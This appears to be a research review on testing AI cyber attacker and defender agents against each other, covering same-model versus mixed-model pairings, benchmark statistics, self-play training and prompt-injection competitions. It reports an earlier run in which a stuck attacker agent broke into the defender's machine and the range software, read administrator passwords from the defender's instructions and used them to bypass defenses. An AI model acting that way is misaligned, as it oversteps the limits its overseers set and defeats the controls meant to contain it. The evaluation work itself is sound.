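The researchers compared each defended session with the undefended session in which the attacker took over more machines. In that comparison, Opus reduced the number of machines taken over from 11 to 6, a 45% drop, and alias2-mini made no difference. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because each defender had only one session and the first undefended session also ended with 6 machines taken over. The researchers blame workstation crashes for the lower number in that undefended session, and they may be right.

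The logs are more helpful because they show what each defender did. Opus changed the passwords on all the company's user accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to guess a login. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools, which had recorded the commands it used to change the other passwords. The attacker logged in to those tools, read a new administrator password in the records, and used it to copy the password data for every account.

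alias2-mini changed none of the account passwords and also left the monitoring tools as they were. In its session, the attacker copied the password data after 1 hour and 44 minutes. Against Opus, this took about four and a half hours. So Opus probably delayed the decisive step by nearly three hours. The paper says that the time to takeover tripled, but it gets that figure from the lengths of the whole sessions, and the attacker already had every account's password data less than halfway through the longer one.

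alias2-mini was better in some ways. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, and removed backdoor accounts that an earlier intruder had left behind. Then, four hours in, it switched off password login on its own machine without setting up another way to log in, and locked itself out. This mistake ended its defense, but the attacker had taken the password data long before.

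On this network, the choice of defender probably mattered. Changing the passwords is a plausible explanation for the delay, and it required more judgment than blocking traffic. It is unclear how much better Opus is at defense, partly because the researchers wrote and tested the defender's instructions with Opus and gave alias2-mini the same ones. They think the smaller model needed more explicit guidance. If so, the instructions suited alias2-mini less well, and some of the difference is due to *r* rather than *d*.

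Six of the nine researchers are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini, and the other three with CYBER RANGES. The paper declares no competing interests. It concludes that models like alias2-mini can be competent defenders, which would suit Alias Robotics. The enterprise result is bad for the company's product, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it.

### A perfect score from a misplaced defense

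CYBER RANGES also provided a military exercise with a healthcare provider and a government agency on about 15 machines. Both defenders had the same head start and kept the attacker from taking over any machine.

Opus's defense seems to account for at least part of its score. It noticed the attacker 32 minutes after the first scan and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block. But the attacker had been noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers think their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks.

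alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine rather than the ones it was supposed to protect. It also watched the internal network while the attacker worked on the outward-facing one. The researchers attribute the successful defense mainly to protections that were already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

In the first undefended session, those protections didn't stop the attacker from taking over three machines in 4 hours and 10 minutes. Against alias2-mini, it took over none in 4 hours and 39 minutes. That defender had done almost nothing relevant, so the difference may be due to chance.

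The attacker also had much less time against the defenders. Without defenders, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over 16 machines, including some outside the original network. The defended sessions each lasted less than seven hours, although the researchers stopped them because the attacker was no longer making progress. Undefended sessions of similar length would be a fairer comparison than the full 48 hours.

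The rules helped the defenders in another way. In earlier runs, attackers that got stuck had tried to break into the defender's machine and the software running the range. One read the defender's instructions on a computer they shared, found the administrator passwords there, and used them to bypass the defenses. The researchers then put the agents on separate machines and told attackers to leave the defender's alone. This made the test cleaner, but a real intruder would have no reason to obey that rule.

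### Changing the whole team

The team contests in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, from October 2025, also pair different models, but unlike the MHBench tests, they score availability. The alias1 team lost to GPT-5 by four machines to two, but against Claude Sonnet 4 on the same ten machines, it won three, tied five and lost two.

The small difference between these records is weak evidence about the models. Two equally good models would split six decisive matches 4–2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time. Results also reversed between opponents on three machines. alias1 beat GPT-5 but lost to Sonnet 4 on a machine called Cowsay, and did the opposite on two others.

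Even a much larger difference couldn't show the effect of changing only the defender, because replacing the opposing team also changes its attacker. The study also has no match between two alias1 teams, which would help show how much scores vary when the models are the same. That variation is worth checking because the 23 matches had a surprisingly lopsided record between supposedly identical teams.

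The same study then compared alias1 in its own harness with four other combinations of model and harness, such as Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. It reports that alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best combination. But alias1's total uses its best scores from four matches, while each rival had only one match. These contests used two machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, which are the only two where alias1 had beaten GPT-5. The 2.6 figure is therefore very weak evidence of how well alias1 would do on other machines.

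### Flaws that both copies miss

Using the same model on both sides might also hide flaws in the defense, a possibility none of these experiments tests. The model may overlook the same flaw in both roles, so the defender leaves it in place, the attacker fails to use it, and the defense looks successful. An attacker running on a different model might find the flaw and get in.

An attacker's oversight can make a network look secure. In the large MHBench network, Opus never found the connection that led to the databases, so the ten flags there were safe even with no defender. Another model might have found it. Because Opus was the attacker in every run, the results can't show how much the defenders benefited from what Opus overlooks.

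*The End of Code Review* (2026) raises a similar concern that if one family of models both writes and reviews a program, the reviewer may miss the kind of flaw that the writer tends to introduce. The paper suggests using several reviewers, possibly on different models.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. This suggests that switching vendors removes only some shared blind spots, and perhaps fewer as models improve, though the evidence isn't specific to security.

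There is also evidence that a model reviewing code can recognize flaws it failed to avoid when writing it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers collected 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem prover had shown to be flawed, and asked the model that wrote each piece to review it. The models correctly identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable.

That result probably somewhat overstates how well the models review code. Every piece of code in the review was flawed, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored perfectly. Writing code is also a different job from attacking a network. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two copies of a model with different instructions will miss the same things.

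In the enterprise range, Opus left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools when it was defending, and found and used them when it was attacking. The attacker didn't share the defender's blind spot, so pairing the model with itself was enough to expose the mistake. Replacing the defender with alias2-mini didn't fix it, because alias2-mini left the same passwords unchanged.

Changing vendors can help with other flaws. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a code reviewer from another vendor caught about two thirds of the flaws that the first vendor's reviewer had missed. But Dahiya and colleagues found code samples that defeated every model they tested, including models built specifically for security.

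Attackers can also benefit from differences between models. XBOW (2025), a company that builds automated attack agents, had pairs of models take turns within a single attack. The pairs solved more challenges than either model alone, and the gain was larger when the two models differed more in which challenges they could solve. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the result is plausible because each model can contribute ideas the other lacks. A defender running on only one of the models may not be prepared for ideas from both.

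Researchers would need results from all four pairings of two models to measure the effect of shared blind spots in a network contest. In the earlier example with X and Y, the log-odds of the two mixed pairings should add up to −1.05 if skills simply add. If copies of one model miss the same flaws more often than different models do, attacks in the mixed pairings should succeed more often, raising the sum above −1.05.

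Suppose the mixed pairings add up to −0.25. The gap is then 0.80, so each same-model pairing is on average 0.40 lower than the two models' separate skills would suggest. Adding 0.40 back would raise Y's success rate from 45% to 55%, and X's from 30% to 39%. That would be a substantial correction for anyone using the original figures to predict attacks by a different model. Skills can fail to add for reasons other than shared blind spots, so researchers would also have to check the logs for flaws that both copies had missed.

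alias2-mini can't serve as the second model in this test, at least on the MHBench networks, because it captured no flags there even without a defender. The experiment needs two models that can both attack successfully, and an arena where neither defender can win by blocking everyone.

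## What same-model tests can still show

Same-model tests can still answer questions that don't depend on which models real attackers and defenders have. They can show how results change as models improve, how a particular kind of help affects each side, and whether identical teams have equal chances in an arena. Developers can also train agents by having copies of a model compete. But predicting how often real attacks succeed also requires tests that pair different models.

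### Tracking change from one model to the next

Researchers can track attack and defense over time by running each new model against itself in the same arena. AISI has done something similar for attack alone, testing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its 32-step company network. Each model had a budget of 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

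The equal budget matters because raising it to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would be enough to take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to nearly 16. Researchers who gave newer models bigger budgets would mistake some of the effect of the extra tokens for progress in the models. In a same-model test, a bigger budget could also favor one role, for example if the attacker agent kept finding new things to try after the defender agent had run out of useful fixes.

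An unchanged arena can also become too easy. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the company network and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Attack ability clearly improved a lot, but researchers can't measure by how much when one model always fails and the others always succeed. If each model had made ten attempts, the results would be consistent with any shift of more than about 1.6 in log-odds. Researchers need several arenas of different difficulty, and they should add harder ones while the old ones still produce both successes and failures.

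Undefended runs would make such a series much more informative. In the earlier formula, the log-odds of a successful attack are *a* − *d* + *r*. Without a defender agent they are just *a* + *r*, so the gap between the undefended and defended results is the model's defense skill, *d*. Here are the earlier same-model results for X and Y with invented undefended results added:

| Model | Attack success, no defender | Attack success against its own copy |
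|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 30% |
| Y | 88% | 45% |

The undefended log-odds rise by about 2.0 from X to Y, which is the gain in attack skill. The gap between the two columns grows by about 1.35, which is the gain in defense skill. Researchers could then predict, without running that pairing, that Y would succeed in 76% of its attacks on X, but the prediction holds only if skills add.

### Isolating one kind of help

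If every agent runs on the same model, researchers can help one agent and see what changes. *Cybersecurity AI* (January 2026) did this in its game-theory experiments, using alias1 in every role and giving planning guidance to only some of the agents.

To produce the guidance, a language model reads an agent's logs and draws an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take from one weakness to the next. A program treats the map as a game in which the attacker chooses a path and the defender chooses where to look. The program then calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The language model turns the result into written guidance and adds it to the agent's instructions. The system updates the guidance about every 80 tool calls.

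Some teams gave this advice only to their attacker agent, some only to their defender agent, and some to both. In some of the teams that advised both, each agent had its own graph and worked separately. In others, the two agents shared one graph and could see each other's work. The teams played on Cowsay and Pingpong, two machines the researchers rated very easy.

| Team with guidance | Opponent | Cowsay, won / lost | Pingpong, won / lost | Combined wins–losses |
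|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | No guidance | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% | 11–14 |
| Defender only | No guidance | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% | 17–9 |
| Both, separate | No guidance | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% | 12–11 |
| Both, shared | No guidance | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% | 19–13 |
| Both, shared | Both, separate | 55.0% / 15.0% | 42.9% / 14.3% | 20–6 |

The remaining matches were ties. The paper gives 25 matches for each pairing on each machine, but percentages of 25 matches would all be multiples of four. The published percentages instead fit totals of 17 to 22 matches, and the last column is reconstructed from those totals.

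The paper concludes that guidance helps defenders more than attackers. The records point that way, but the difference between 17–9 and 11–14 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). The paper also takes its headline ratios from whichever machine gave the better result. It reports that the sharing team beat the unguided team by about 1.8 to 1, but that ratio comes from Pingpong. On Cowsay, the sharing team won eight and lost seven.

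The 20–6 record is stronger evidence. If sharing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But the sharing agents had a common graph and could also see each other's work, and no unguided team had that view without the graph. Communication alone may explain their wins. The two machines in a match are identical, so when the attacker agent finds a flaw in the opponent's machine, its teammate learns about a flaw in their own.

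The paper reports these contests only as wins, ties and losses, so we also can't tell whether guided defenders stopped more attacks or just kept their services running more reliably. Break-in and patching rates would have shown which.

In a separate experiment with no opposing agent, attackers with the written advice succeeded in 6 of 14 runs, and unguided attackers in 2 of 15 (*p* = 0.11). Advice may help against a passive target but not against an active opponent. The researchers suggest that guided attackers kept pursuing routes that no longer worked. Neither result is strong enough to establish this difference, but the possibility is a good reason to test any new tool in a contest before concluding which side it helps.

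Larger experiments on a related problem show that such help can matter a lot. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied attackers that slip misleading text into the material an AI agent reads, mostly to make it leak secrets or follow false instructions. In a competition where every harness used the same open-weight model, attack success varied by 26.5 percentage points between defender harnesses and by 23.3 between attacker harnesses.

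In another test, the only change was that the defending model could remember the attacker's earlier attempts. Attack success fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17 of 54. The attacker's instructions stayed the same, so the memory is the likely cause.

### Checking the arena for bias

Two identical teams should win equally often, so a lopsided result can reveal a bias in the arena. The 9–2 split in the 23-match study could be a sign of such a bias, but 11 decisive matches are too few to confirm it. If one team really had a 60% chance of winning each decisive match, researchers would need about 200 decisive matches for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. At the study's draw rate and model costs, that would take about 420 matches and cost $3,500. If a bias did appear, researchers could swap the teams' machines and starting order to find the cause.

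Same-model play can also test an arena in which the two sides have different jobs. *RuleSmith* (2026) did this for a simple strategy game between the Empire, which has farmers and soldiers, and the Nomads, who have faster cavalry. Language models played both sides while a search program adjusted 12 settings, such as the damage from an attack and the cost of a new unit. Under the game's default settings, the Empire won 11.3% of 300 games. After tuning with the same model on both sides, it won 47.6% of 500.

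The researchers also tuned the game with a small model playing the Empire and a large one playing the Nomads. The table shows how often the Empire won under each set of rules, with 100 games per result.

| Players | Rules tuned with two large models | Rules tuned with small Empire, large Nomads |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 53% | 81% |
| Small Empire, large Nomads | 24% | 47% |
| Large Empire, small Nomads | 81% | 91% |
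| Both large | 51% | 75% |

The rules in the last column looked fair when the Empire had the weaker model because they favored the Empire enough to offset that weakness. Playing equal models against each other exposed the bias. A cyber range could have the same problem. If a weak defender holds off a strong attacker half the time, the network's design may account for much of the defender's success.

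Tuning a cyber range until attacks succeed 50% of the time would make it good at detecting changes between models, but that success rate wouldn't be evidence that attack and defense are balanced.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Self-play training changes the models as they compete. In a 2026 course project, two Stanford students used it to train an attacker agent and a defender agent from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on a network of four machines with many flaws. The attacker earned more reward the further it got, from stealing passwords to reading an administrator's flag. The defender lost reward when the attacker made progress and gained some for closing flaws.

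| Result | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker stole passwords | 5% of episodes | 71% of episodes |
| Attacker captured a user's flag | 2% of episodes | 21% of episodes |
| Defender's commands ran properly | 51% | 76% |

Each column comes from a single run, so the results are preliminary. They also cover only two of the four possible pairings, because the untrained attacker met only the untrained defender and the trained attacker met only the trained one. Running the trained attacker against the untrained defender would show whether the defender had learned to stop anything. A command can also run properly without helping, as in one episode where the defender deleted flawed web pages one after another while the attacker took a password from the database and logged in with it.

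The attacker's large gain doesn't show that the model is naturally better at attack. The students gave the network so many overlapping flaws that fixing one wouldn't keep the attacker out. The rewards also strongly affected what the attacker learned to do. At first it learned to repeat harmless network scans, because every valid command earned a small bonus. Under another version, it stole passwords and went no further. It captured the administrator's flag only after the students changed the rewards.

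OpenAI ran into a different problem with *GPT-Red* (July 2026), which attacks AI models rather than networks. In early experiments, the attacker trained against a single defender and often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI then used many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

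The developers also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, so they had not merely adapted to their latest opponent. The Stanford project would need a similar comparison to show the same of its own attackers.

Separate training also ends the symmetry of a same-model test. Two agents that start as copies become different models once training changes their parameters separately, so a contest between them is a mixed pairing. The attacker may then win because it learned more from its training. *ACEA* notes that some methods keep one model in both roles, while others separate the roles because the two training goals can conflict. Only the first approach leaves a model that researchers can test against itself.

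### Filling in the pairing table

To estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, researchers need the success rate for every pairing in the table and an estimate of how often each pairing occurs. They multiply each success rate by that pairing's share of encounters and add up the results. The table below does this for X and Y. The 76% comes from the earlier case in which Y is much better than X at both jobs.

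| Pairing | Attack success | Share of encounters, attackers ahead | Share of encounters, defenders ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X attacks X | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Y attacks Y | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Y attacks X | 76% | 50% | 10% |
| X attacks Y | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **All encounters** | | **54%** | **28%** |

When attackers are ahead, the overall success rate is 0.5 × 76 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 10 = 54%. Swapping the 0.5 and 0.1 weights nearly halves that rate, although neither model has changed. The same-model results are 30% and 45% in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case we are in.

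Running more matches would help little. With 100 runs per pairing, the 54% would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way because of chance, but it could move by 26 points depending on which model each side has.

Researchers could start by estimating how many attackers and how many defenders have each model. If 70% of attackers and 30% of defenders had Y, and they met at random, the shares would be almost the same as in the case where attackers are ahead. But attackers choose their targets. If they could recognize organizations that still used X and attacked only those, the overall success rate would rise from 54% to 62%. Researchers therefore need to know the share of attacks that involve each pairing of models, and a survey of which models organizations have bought would not be enough.

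The table also needs a column for organizations with no defender agent, which may be the most common targets at present. If six in ten attacks target these organizations and 85% of those attacks succeed, the overall success rate becomes 73% when attackers are ahead and 62% when defenders are ahead. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 11 because a better defensive model doesn't help organizations that don't use one.

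A plain average of the cells would avoid estimating these shares, but it treats every pairing as equally common. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows another problem with plain averages. In its example, three agents beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so none is best. Adding a second copy of one agent makes the agent that beats it look best. This could easily happen in a cyber table if a company released several nearly identical models. The paper proposes weights that don't change when someone adds a copy. Shares of real encounters also have this property, since the copies divide the original model's share between them.

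Jain and colleagues tested attacks on AI agents using Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each model attacking all three, including itself. They ran 105 battles for each of the nine pairings. Averaged over the three attackers, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. None of the network contests described earlier comes close to covering every pairing of its models.

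Those averages hide large differences between kinds of attack. Jain and colleagues repeated two of their 21 scenarios with 60 battles per defender. In one, the defender guarded a password, and attacks succeeded 30 times against Opus but 3 times against Gemini. In the other, the attacker faked authority to try to get a research paper accepted, and attacks succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Opus. Which model is the safer defender depends on which attack is more common, so a good estimate needs the share of each kind of attack as well as the share of each pairing.

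If skills add, as in the earlier formula, a large table can be filled in without testing every pairing. Ten models make 100 pairings, but the whole table depends on only 19 independent numbers. Nineteen well-chosen pairings could determine those numbers, and extra pairings could test the formula. The ten same-model pairings alone would be nine too few.

### What a convincing study would report

A study that wanted to say whether new models help attackers or defenders more would report:

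- All pairings of at least two models that can both attack successfully, plus each attacker's results with no defender agent.
- Repeated runs of every pairing on several networks, including the number of runs and the spread of results on each network.
- Availability, preferably as the share of legitimate requests that still worked. Jain and colleagues checked for a similar problem by giving defenders ordinary tasks, and the median team passed 96.6% of them at the first attempt. A defender that blocked everything would have failed.
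- Results by role, such as break-ins, correct patches and intruders removed, rather than only which team won.
- Results with misuse filters on and off, with refusals counted separately. AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so its results describe what the models can do and not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

With two models, this gives six combinations of attacker and defender, counting the runs with no defender. Running each combination with both sides' filters on and again with both off makes twelve. A hundred runs of each would total 1,200 and cost roughly $10,000 at the 23-match study's rate of about $8 a match, though longer contests on realistic networks could cost far more.
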